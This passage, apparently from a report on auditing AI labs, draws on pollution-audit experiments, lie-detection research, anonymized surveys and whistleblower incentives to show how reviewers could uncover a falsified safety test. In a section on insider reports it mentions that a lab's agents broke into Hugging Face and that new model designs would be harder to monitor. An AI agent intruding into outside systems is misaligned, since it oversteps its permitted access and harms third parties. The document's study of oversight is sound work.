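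The direct evidence for unannounced inspections is weaker than these cases suggest. In a randomized trial in Danish public hospitals, published in 2017, Ehlers and colleagues compared twelve hospitals that had accreditation surveys without notice with eleven that had announced ones. The surveyors found no significant difference in how well the two groups met the standards. The trial was small, however, and notice may have made little difference because a hospital can't easily rebuild its routines in the weeks before a survey. Surprise should matter more when the inspected party can fix or hide the problem quickly. For example, a lab could replace one test result in minutes, while building a missing safety team would take months.

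### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

So far the inspector has honestly tried to catch violations. In most industries, though, companies choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, published as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

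Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit an annual audit by a private firm. The plants hired the auditors directly and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were presumably making up some readings, since the fee wouldn't have covered taking them all. The rules looked strict on paper, since a firm could audit a plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

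The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned to the plants unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the 20% rate but not which readings the engineers would repeat. The median repeat visit took place 10 days after the audit.
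4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

At the end, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter in the air, but the engineers found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Plants knew when the auditors were coming and may have run more cleanly that day, but this wouldn't easily explain why so many readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

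The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the change didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The improvement wasn't complete, since 39% of the new system's particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

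The plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made the cuts and many of them remained over the limit. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which rarely shut down plants slightly over the limit but often shut down plants at more than ten times the limit. The average effect also depends partly on a few extreme readings, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1%.

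The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect, since reported pollution jumped in the new system when the bonus began but stayed flat in the old one. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher fees without repeat visits would give dishonest auditors more money, and repeat visits wouldn't help much if plants could still choose the most lenient auditor.

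Gujarat adopted the reform statewide in 2015, using software to assign auditors at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if the engineers who repeat the auditors' readings start colluding with them.

### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

An auditor's approval is worth little if nobody trusts it, so concern for reputation might keep auditors accurate without all these rules. The same researchers tested this idea on Gujarat's old system in *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Of the 17 audit firms whose accuracy they could measure, 15 reported too little pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant amount. The worst understated it by 1.5 standard deviations. But a few firms were roughly accurate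 and still found clients.

An audit firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, though with so few firms this difference could be chance. The more accurate firm's clients also faced about 22% fewer costly penalties. The researchers' best explanation is that cleaner plants hired strict auditors to show the regulator they had nothing to hide, while dirtier plants hired lenient ones.

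Reputation therefore supported a small honest part of the market and left the rest corrupt. A similar split among reviewers of AI labs could still be useful, because a lab's choice of a lenient reviewer would be a warning sign if outsiders knew which reviewers were lenient. The regulator in Gujarat said it could tell good auditors from bad, and it could check their work against its own inspections. Nobody has a similar record for reviewers of AI labs, and reviewers such as METR depend on good relations with the labs for access.

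Having only a few auditors in the market might help, because each would have more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument but point out that the risk to reputation didn't keep credit ratings reliable before the 2008 financial crisis, though only a few agencies dominated that business. Arthur Andersen also had a valuable reputation, yet it audited Enron until Enron collapsed. An auditor's reputation suffers only after someone else discovers the failure, so this incentive is weakest when failures are well hidden.

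### Surprise inside a secure building

Surprise visits are harder at an AI lab than at a textile plant. An engineer in Gujarat could take a water sample at the outlet pipe and leave. A reviewer at a lab needs an account on internal systems, someone to explain the logs, and access to material that rival companies and foreign governments would like to steal. A lab with good security would not let people in just because they claimed to be inspectors. Unannounced visits could also interrupt urgent work. The lab might reasonably withhold sensitive files until its lawyers had read the request, and that delay would give anyone hiding something time to act.

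These are good reasons not to visit unannounced, but most of the benefit of surprise comes from the lab not knowing which items reviewers will check. The lab could clear a small team of reviewers in advance and give them permanent, read-only access to copies of its logs. The team could then request a particular test file at any time and expect it within an hour. Even a scheduled visit can include surprises if the reviewers choose the releases, tests and staff after they arrive.

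Brundage and colleagues propose letting only a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive information, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also recommend continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as the configuration of a deployed model. Like the EPA's daily monitors, this would leave the lab no unmonitored days to exploit. However, the lab would know exactly which systems were monitored, and the monitoring would miss anything done outside them.

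### What a lab audit could copy

The repeat readings are the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to transfer. A second team could rerun a random 20% of the first reviewer's tests on the same checkpoint. This should work better than it did for pollution, because a saved checkpoint stays the same while pollution changes from day to day. Results can still vary between runs, so the teams would need to agree beforehand on how large a difference is suspicious. The second team should also have its own access to the checkpoint. If the lab chose the copy that both teams tested, their results could match even if it was the wrong model.

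An accuracy bonus has a similar weakness, because it rewards agreement between two teams, and both could miss the same deviation. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. For a lab, this would mean paying reviewers partly according to how many planted false records they find.

Central payment would also be fairly simple. Labs could pay a levy into a fund that hires reviewers at a fixed rate. Somebody independent of the labs would have to run the fund, or it would have the same conflict of interest as reviewers whom the labs pay directly. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. They also want a public body to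 oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

Random assignment is harder, because few organizations can review a leading lab and each lab's systems take time to learn. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms in each year of the experiment. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year, so that it doesn't have to learn a new client's systems each year. With only three or four qualified reviewers, a lab could still guess who would come next and try to win them over. But it couldn't dismiss the reviewer it was assigned, as plants in Gujarat had done to keep their auditors lenient.

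A better audit also needs someone to act on its findings. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and the plants most exposed to that threat were the ones that reduced their pollution. If the worst penalty an AI lab faced for a falsified test was a $1 million fine, an audit that caught it would be more honest than today's arrangements but might not change the lab's behavior much.

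## Can interviews and staff surveys reveal what insiders hide?

The falsified test result in the running example may leave no trace in the release file, but at least one person at the lab knows about it, and a few others may have noticed something odd. A reviewer could ask them. Homewood and colleagues say reviewers can learn what nobody writes down through staff interviews, casual conversations and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows one piece of work from start to finish. They note that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they haven't shared with upper management. But whoever falsified the result will presumably lie, and others who know about it may be afraid to speak.

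### Liars are hard to spot

People are bad at detecting lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without special training or aids. Participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

Suppose one in ten of the people a reviewer interviews is lying. If the reviewer is as good at detecting lies as the average person in these studies, someone who seems to be lying has a 12% chance of actually lying, barely more than the 10% chance for any interviewee. The reviewer may also suspect the wrong person. Hartwig and Bond (2011) found in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, so a flustered junior engineer could look guiltier than a polished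 executive.

Professional experience doesn't reliably help people detect deception. Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, describe earlier experiments in which experienced accountants judging simulated audit interviews did no better than chance. For their own experiment, they gave 31 auditors, who averaged 24 years in the job, excerpts from calls in which chief executives answered analysts' questions. The auditors knew that half of the companies in the pool had committed fraud. They spotted only 43% of the frauds, according to the University of Illinois.

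That figure rose to 70% when the researchers told auditors to listen for negative emotion, because deceivers often feel uncomfortable about what they are saying. This is encouraging, but the excerpts came from just ten companies, and the researchers already knew from earlier work that the recordings contained this cue. Hobson and colleagues think auditors learn to overlook warning signs because a false accusation harms them more than a missed fraud. An auditor who voices suspicion creates extra work and tension with the client, and may get a worse performance review.

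### Questions with checkable answers

An engineer who says "I looked over the results at my desk" gives a reviewer little to check. If she says she messaged a colleague about the results at six o'clock, the reviewer can look for the message. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) reviews research showing that liars tend to give fewer checkable details than truth-tellers, by about 0.49 standard deviations.

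By itself, a difference of that size would let a reviewer classify only about 60% of people correctly, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) found that the effect is smaller when people have an incentive to seem credible, as everyone in a compliance review does. Counting checkable details is therefore a poor way to detect lies, and it is much more useful to check them.

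A reviewer can also interview people separately about the same event and compare their accounts. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) individually interviewed pairs of people about a lunch they said they had eaten together at a restaurant. Liars could prepare for the usual opening questions, but they had more trouble agreeing on things they hadn't expected to discuss, such as where people sat or the order of events. By comparing each pair's answers to the unexpected questions, the researchers could correctly classify up to 80% of liars and truth-tellers. Comparing drawings of the restaurant worked especially well.

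Unexpected questions would probably work less well at a lab. Colleagues who cover up one test result really did work together that week, so they can describe almost everything truthfully and only need to agree on one lie. Unexpected questions are part of a "cognitive" approach that tries to make lying more mentally demanding. *A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) estimated the approach's accuracy at 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Brennen and Magnussen report that critics reanalyzed the same data and found a much smaller advantage, and that the strongest support came from the least reliable data.

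### Holding back the evidence

Brennen and Magnussen consider the strategic use of evidence the most promising method that doesn't require a machine. The interviewer gathers evidence beforehand but doesn't reveal it at first. The interviewee gives a full account, then answers narrower questions that rule out innocent explanations. The interviewer discloses the evidence only after that, often one piece at a time.

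The method relies on liars and truth-tellers handling information differently. Innocent people usually tell the whole story because they expect others to believe it, according to Pérez-Campos Mayoral, Severino and colleagues (2025) in *Scientific Interrogation*. Guilty people avoid or deny whatever they think the interviewer doesn't know, and they contradict the evidence if they guess wrong. Showing them the evidence at the start lets them build a story around it.

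In the best-known test, Hartwig and colleagues (2006) had 82 Swedish police trainees interview mock suspects. Trainees who had learned the method judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for the others. A later American study found a smaller benefit, with trained interviewers judging 65% correctly and untrained ones 43%. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues, who include two of the method's leading researchers, suggest that experienced professionals find it harder to change how they interview.

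*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (Oleszkiewicz and Watson, 2021) found that guilty people contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers disclosed it late or gradually. It also found signs that small studies were exaggerating some of the effects. Brennen and Magnussen cite two large pooled estimates, 1.06 and 1.72 standard deviations, but these come from a small body of research in which volunteers typically committed a mock crime and had little to lose.

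Field evidence is more limited. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Practitioner-Designed Science-Based Interviewing and Interrogation Course*, Russano, Meissner and colleagues studied real suspect interviews by 43 US investigators before and after a five-day course that taught a broader set of techniques. Investigators who used the techniques more got more cooperation, information and admissions. The study doesn't show that they became better at telling who was lying.

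Suppose again that one in ten interviewees is lying, and that the method works equally well on liars and truth-tellers. At 65% accuracy, a person the reviewer judges to be lying has a 17% chance of actually lying. At 85.4%, the chance is 39%, so most people under suspicion would still be honest. Innocent people also contradict the evidence, so Brennen and Magnussen treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further. This approach suits a reviewer, since an audit finding should rest on records anyway.

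### An interview plan for the release rule

In the running example, suppose the reviewer already has the job scheduler's log, which shows one run of the twelfth test on the final checkpoint, on Tuesday evening. The release file omits that run's result but contains a passing result dated Wednesday, when the log shows no run. This looks suspicious but isn't conclusive, because an engineer could have rerun the test by hand on another machine. The reviewer therefore still needs the interview to establish whether the result was falsified.

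The reviewer should choose the interviewees, using system records that show who started the tests, signed the approval and released the model. If the lab proposes someone else because the right person is busy, the reviewer should record the substitution and ask again. Interviewing a few people from other releases also helps, so that nobody can tell which release prompted the questions. The reviewer should interview everyone separately on the same day, without managers in the room. Employees may reasonably want a lawyer, but the company's lawyer represents the company, not the employees.

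**The engineer who ran the tests.** The reviewer starts by asking for an account of the whole week, from the moment the final checkpoint arrived. Narrower questions follow:

- Which tests ran more than once?
- Did anyone run a test outside the scheduler?
- How does a result get from the test system into the release file, and who can edit it there?

By now the engineer has either mentioned Tuesday's run or given an account that rules it out. The reviewer then shows the engineer the Tuesday entry, listens to the explanation, and then asks about the missing run on Wednesday.

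The reviewer asks the executive who signed what they looked at beforehand and has them open it on screen. The reviewer also asks which of the twelve results came closest to the limit and when the executive heard that the last test had finished. An executive who can't answer may have signed without reading anything. That would be worth reporting as a weak control even if nobody falsified a result.

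**The person who shipped the model** may know nothing about the test but will probably remember whether the launch date moved. The reviewer asks them when they learned that testing was complete, who told them, and whether anyone put the launch on hold. If they recall a sudden hold on Tuesday night that ended on Wednesday morning, they have given useful evidence without accusing anyone.

The reviewer also asks all three to sketch how a test result reaches the executive, because they probably won't have rehearsed a drawing. The table shows which contradictions would matter.

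| Account | Conflicting evidence | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer says the twelfth test ran only on Wednesday | The log shows a run on Tuesday and none on Wednesday | Tuesday's run crashed, and the rerun took place on another machine |
| The executive remembers hearing about a failed test | The file shows twelve passes | The executive is thinking of another model |
| The person who shipped the model got final clearance on Tuesday | The signature is from Wednesday | The clearance was only provisional |

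Disagreements about who attended a meeting or whether it took place before lunch don't mean much, because honest people forget such things. The reviewer should follow up every serious contradiction the same day by requesting relevant evidence, such as another machine's records or a crash report, before anyone has time to fabricate it.

Withholding evidence is different from inventing it. Russano and colleagues warn that interrogators who lie or bluff about their evidence can produce false confessions. A reviewer who claimed to have a log that didn't exist would also lose the staff's trust, which they would need for the next review.

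### Why people who know stay quiet

Careful questioning can expose a liar, but it does less to help an honest employee who is afraid to talk. Some people come forward unasked, though a reviewer can't count on it. Homewood and colleagues divide the causes of self-censorship into three groups:

- **Psychological:** Employees fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or believe that speaking up won't change anything.
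- **Organizational:** They want to keep their high pay, or their team has an understanding that nobody talks. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which groups behaved dishonestly when they shared a reward. A successful launch or a rising company valuation could have the same effect at a lab.
- **Legal:** Employees may worry that talking to a reviewer breaches a confidentiality agreement. The company has its own concern, because a review showing that it knew of a danger and did nothing could help someone sue it for negligence.

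A lab can ease much of its staff's legal worry by telling them in writing what they may share with the reviewer. Homewood and colleagues also suggest whistleblower protections, private interviews, anonymous surveys, and bonuses for compliance. The bonuses could backfire, because staff who are paid for a clean record have another reason to hide a deviation. Reading more of the staff's messages could also backfire, since people may move sensitive conversations to channels that leave no record.

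Private interviews offer staff limited protection when a reviewer talks to only a few people, as METR did with nine OpenAI researchers. A manager who reads the findings may be able to guess who said what.

### Hiding each answer but estimating the total

Survey researchers have worked on this problem since 1965, when Stanley Warner proposed randomized response. In one version, each respondent secretly rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a 1 or 2 must answer "yes", whatever the truth. Everyone else answers honestly. A "yes" could then mean only that the die came up 1 or 2, but the researcher can still estimate how many people had something to report. If π is the chance of a forced "yes":

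true share = (share answering yes − π) ÷ (1 − π)

Suppose 300 employees answer the question "In the past year, have you seen anyone replace a test result with a better one?" The forced share is one third. If 120 people, or 40%, say "yes", the estimate is:

(0.40 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333) = 0.10

An estimated 10% of the staff, or 30 people, have seen it happen. Any individual "yes" has only a 25% chance of coming from someone who has. The estimate is imprecise because the number of forced answers varies by chance. Its 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

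The method also fails if people don't follow the die. An employee who has seen nothing may be unwilling to answer "yes" to an alarming question because of a roll. If 30 of the roughly 100 people who roll a 1 or 2 answer "no" instead, only 90 people in total say "yes", and the estimate falls to minus 5%. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports that studies have found this to be common. As fewer people give the forced "yes", each remaining "yes" looks more incriminating, so even more people avoid it.

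A list experiment hides each person's answer to a sensitive question in a count. Half the staff see four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week", and report only how many are true for them. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. If the first group averages 2.10 and the second 2.25, the sensitive statement is true for about 15% of people. But anyone who answers "five" reveals that the sensitive statement is true for them. Employees can also give a low number to be safe, and Boudreau and colleagues point out that managers could tell them to.

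### Altered answers in Bangladeshi garment factories

Boudreau and colleagues tested a method they call hard garbling, which doesn't depend on respondents following instructions. The survey system records every "yes" as "yes" but changes a random share of the "no" answers to "yes". Nobody has to say anything untrue, and anyone recorded as a "yes" can say the system changed their answer.

The researchers tried hard garbling at two factories belonging to a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers phoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their direct supervisor had threatened them, physically harmed them or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned workers to direct questions or to hard garbling with a one-in-five alteration rate. Before questioning the hard garbling group, they explained the system and tested whether workers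 understood it. Some workers in each group also had a longer, friendlier conversation with the interviewer, or didn't have to name their team and supervisor.

| Type of harassment | Reported under the standard direct survey | Increase from hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points |

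These increases already exclude the artificial "yes" answers. Reports of physical and sexual harassment nearly quadrupled. Neither the friendlier conversation nor leaving out the team's name had a statistically significant effect, though there was weak evidence that leaving out the name increased reports of physical harassment. Workers in both groups had been promised confidentiality, so that promise alone wasn't enough.

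Confusion could have produced some of the extra reports. About 9% of the workers under hard garbling got at least one comprehension question wrong. When the researchers counted all those workers' answers as "no", the increases shrank to between 3.6 and 3.8 points but remained significant. They also asked everyone directly about another sensitive topic, supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. The two groups gave similar answers, so the method apparently hadn't just made workers more willing to complain in general.

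Nobody knows how much harassment took place, so the experiment can't show how many victims still kept quiet. The researchers also couldn't check individual reports. They assumed that workers didn't invent harassment, which seems reasonable given the stigma but may not hold at a lab where colleagues are feuding. The protection also depended on the people running the survey. One interviewer didn't follow the procedure for recording answers, and the researchers discarded that person's 101 surveys. Interviewers also heard each real answer. A lab could avoid that with an online form run by an outside organization, though staff would still have to trust whoever wrote the software.

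Another reason for caution is that the factory workers were reporting harm to themselves, whereas an engineer who has seen a falsified test is a witness. Boudreau and colleagues note that witnesses run the same risk of retaliation as victims and may gain less from reporting. Their results also count against the common safeguard of waiting for two people to complain. Only 8% of teams with at least one worker who reported sexual harassment had a second, so a company that waited would miss most cases. A lab that ignored lone reports of a falsified test could make the same mistake.

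### A safety team of twenty

Suppose a safety team has twenty members, and three of them know about the falsified result. The table compares the methods on the generous assumption that all three are willing to say "yes" and everyone follows the instructions. The third column gives the chance that the survey would show that someone knows, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Method | Typical error in the estimate of three people | Chance of ruling out "nobody knows" | Chance that a recorded "yes" is genuine |
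|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | None | 100% | 100% |
| Randomized response with a die | 2.9 people | 17% | 35% |
| List experiment, ten people per list | About 9 people | About 10% | No "yes" on record |
| Hard garbling, each "no" altered with a one-in-five chance | 2.1 people | 24% | 47% |
| Hard garbling, exactly four of the twenty chosen in advance | 0.8 people | More than 99% | 47% |

The die and the list experiment are useless here because, in a group this small, chance variation hides three real answers. Altering each "no" independently is hardly better.

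The last method works because it removes most of the chance variation. Before the survey, the system picks four of the twenty people and records "yes" for them whatever they answer. The total is exactly four if nobody knows anything, so a total of five or more means somebody really said "yes". Boudreau and colleagues used a similar system in the factories, where they aimed to preset two of every ten answers.

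But the same precision weakens the protection. A manager who sees a total of six knows that at least two people spoke up. If only three people could have seen the failed test, the manager has a good idea who they are, even though hard garbling prevents anyone from identifying individual answers in the data. Repeating the survey with a new random selection each month creates another problem if the records leak. Someone who keeps answering "no" has less than a 1% chance of showing "yes" three times in a row, so three in a row would strongly suggest that the person had really answered "yes" at least once. Keeping the same four preset people each time would prevent this.

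The reviewer also can't ask which test or model a "yes" concerned, because the answer may be artificial and any detail would expose a real one. In a team of twenty, the reviewer could at most learn from the survey that a problem exists and that the release records deserve a full check. Staff may not consider that worth the risk of answering.

The method makes more sense across several labs. An independent body could survey 500 safety staff, preset exactly 100 of the answers and publish only the total. If 25 people, or 5%, knew of a falsified result and said so, the estimate would have a margin of error of about one percentage point. Managers couldn't tell from the total whether anyone at their own lab had reported a falsified result. The survey would only estimate the number of witnesses, though, and all 25 could have seen the same falsified test.

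## When do insiders report a hidden deviation?

An anonymous survey can estimate how many people at a lab know about a falsified test, but a reviewer also has to find out which test was falsified. The quickest way is for an insider to report it. Tips expose more of the known frauds against employers than any other source, but the people at an AI lab who could give one have a lot to lose.

### What a witness has to weigh

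In the running example, suppose a second engineer saw the twelfth test fail on Tuesday evening and later noticed a pass in the release file. She can't be sure anyone cheated, because a colleague may have fixed a bug and rerun the test properly. She also has little proof, and copying the logs could breach her confidentiality agreement. Noting the date and the machine would be safer, and a reviewer with access could then find the original record.

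Suppose an employee expects to receive $2 million in shares over the next few years and sees a 25% chance of losing them if she reports. Her expected loss is $500,000, not counting lost salary or legal fees. California's SB 53 offers no reward for reporting. If it paid 30% of the fine, the highest rate under the US False Claims Act, she would get at most $300,000 from a $1 million penalty, and only if the state won. If the state had a 50% chance of winning, that reward would be worth $150,000 to her, far less than her expected loss, so she would still have to report mostly out of conscience.

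The $2 million is invented but realistic. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, and expected to forfeit shares that the New York Times valued at about $1.7 million. OpenAI then said it was removing some of the harshest terms from its agreements, and it set up an anonymous hotline, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reported that whistleblowers asked the SEC that July to investigate the company's earlier non-disclosure agreements.

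An insider also has to guess whether anyone will act on a report. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter by 20 House Democrats, which cites the New York Times. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company's monitoring of its latest models during tests was inadequate. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the launches on schedule. Months later, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. If this account is accurate, the two employees raised their concern with management, as companies ask staff to do, and it made no difference.

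### Who exposes corporate fraud, and what money changes

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how reported frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 19% of them, industry regulators 16%, auditors 14%, the media 14% and the SEC 6%. People whose job was to find fraud discovered 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened US accounting rules in 2002, and slightly more than half afterwards.

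Tips expose a larger share of the frauds that employees commit against their employers, where the company usually wants to know. A lab that hides a failed test to protect a launch is more like the companies that Dyck and colleagues studied, so their lower figure is the better guide, though it is only a share of detected frauds.

The False Claims Act lets researchers compare employees who can earn a reward with those who can't. Under this law, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. Health care companies sell heavily to the government, so their employees can often sue under it. In the version of the study published in 2010, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. Other differences between the industries could explain part of the gap. Dyck and colleagues also found that the rewards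 did not lead to more frivolous suits.

Of the employees who came forward and whose names became public, 82% said that the company responded by firing them, pushing them out or significantly changing their duties.

Rewards may also prevent fraud. Heemin Lee's research on companies covered by state versions of the False Claims Act suggests that these laws can help deter it, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*

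Business groups object that rewards encourage employees to bypass their company's own reporting system. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) would cap the award at 10% for anyone who sues without reporting internally first, and would ban suits once the company has itself reported the fraud to the government. The ban could help with AI labs, because it would give a lab a reason to confess before an employee reported it. Whether the cap would help depends on how well the lab's internal reporting system works.

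Eugene Soltes tested almost 250 company hotlines by contacting them about possible misconduct. At roughly one in five, he ran into an obstacle that made reporting harder. An auditor who checks only that a hotline exists would miss these obstacles. A reviewer could test an AI lab's hotline by contacting it, as Soltes did.

### Why acting on every tip can backfire

Suppose a regulator investigates every release that an insider reports, and no others. The lab's managers then know that any investigation means somebody talked. If only three people saw the release fail a test, a manager can threaten all three in advance, and won't have to carry out the threat as long as they stay quiet.

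In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) model this problem as a game between a regulator, a possible wrongdoer and a witness whom the wrongdoer can punish. They conclude that the regulator has to blur the link between reports and investigations by leaving some reports alone and investigating some cases that nobody reported. According to the published version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, a regulator that responds too readily to reports shuts down communication.

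Suppose managers think there is a 20% chance that someone has reported a release. The table shows what they would believe after an investigation began.

| Chance of investigation after a report | Chance without a report | Managers' belief that someone reported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60% | 20% | 43% |
| 15% | 5% | 43% |
| 90% | 30% | 43% |

The random investigations also make threats harder to sustain. A manager who has promised to punish the witnesses if an investigation starts must now sometimes either punish people who kept quiet or back down.

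In the last three rows, an investigation is three times as likely after a report as without one, so managers learn the same amount from an investigation about whether someone reported. The paper's practical advice is therefore to get people to complain first, then increase enforcement without making investigations more revealing. A regulator could start by investigating 15% of the time after a report and 5% without one, wait until staff trusted the policy, and then move up to 90% and 30%.

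The drawback is that some true reports go uninvestigated, which is hard to accept when one concerns a dangerous model. AI labs make so few releases that reviewers can mostly avoid this problem by examining every one and asking for the raw logs of all twelve tests each time. A tip would then only have to change which log they read first, so managers couldn't tell from the visit whether anyone had sent one.

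A reviewer should also be careful about adding up complaints. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models a system that pools accusations about different offenses to decide whether someone committed at least one of them. When the punishment is severe, witness reports in this model become almost uninformative and offenses are frequent. A reviewer who receives complaints about three different tests should therefore check each test separately.

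### The three researchers OpenAI fired

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It gave few details, but said they had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

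The House Democrats' letter refers to reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety research group Redwood Research. Disappearing messages destroy evidence, but they are also a normal precaution for people who discuss sensitive work. OpenAI had recent reason to worry about security. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

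The three gave their own account to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that they never believed they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR.
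- Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable to humans. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

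They also deny leaking the information behind a news article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. It is also unclear whether any of the information concerned a deviation from a safety framework. The House Democrats' letter calls the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but that may be the wrong term, because the researchers describe ordinary work with outside experts rather than an attempt to expose hidden wrongdoing.

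The critics' argument doesn't depend on that label. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) point out that OpenAI had just promised to work with independent evaluators and then reportedly fired people for sharing information with them. The writers help AI whistleblowers, so they aren't neutral. But Korbak and colleagues make a similar point from inside the company, where they say staff can no longer tell what is allowed. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals, an engineer who knows only what the company has published would reasonably become more cautious about talking to a reviewer. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules on outside contacts, as the three have asked.

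### A resignation without an accusation

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned at about the same time. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken" and that its method of releasing products and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He added that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time to consider big changes. OpenAI replied that it is improving its safeguards and holds models back when it needs to.

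Press accounts of the essay mention no falsified result, skipped approval or other specific breach. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarizes his complaint as one about culture, not a missing rule. This is notable because few people knew the published reports better than he did, but it isn't evidence that all the results in them were genuine. Someone who compiles a report from other teams' results may have no way of knowing that one of them came from an older checkpoint. The essay is most useful to reviewers as a reason to look closely at tests that staff finished in a hurry.

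### Which reports the law protects

SB 53 bars large developers from retaliating against safety staff who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law requires a developer to follow its own published framework and forbids materially false statements about whether it does, so the falsified test could violate the law in two ways. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share reports with directors every quarter, except with any director the report accuses.

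These protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The engineer who ran the test would probably qualify, but the person who shipped the model might not. That person could instead rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government or to a superior.

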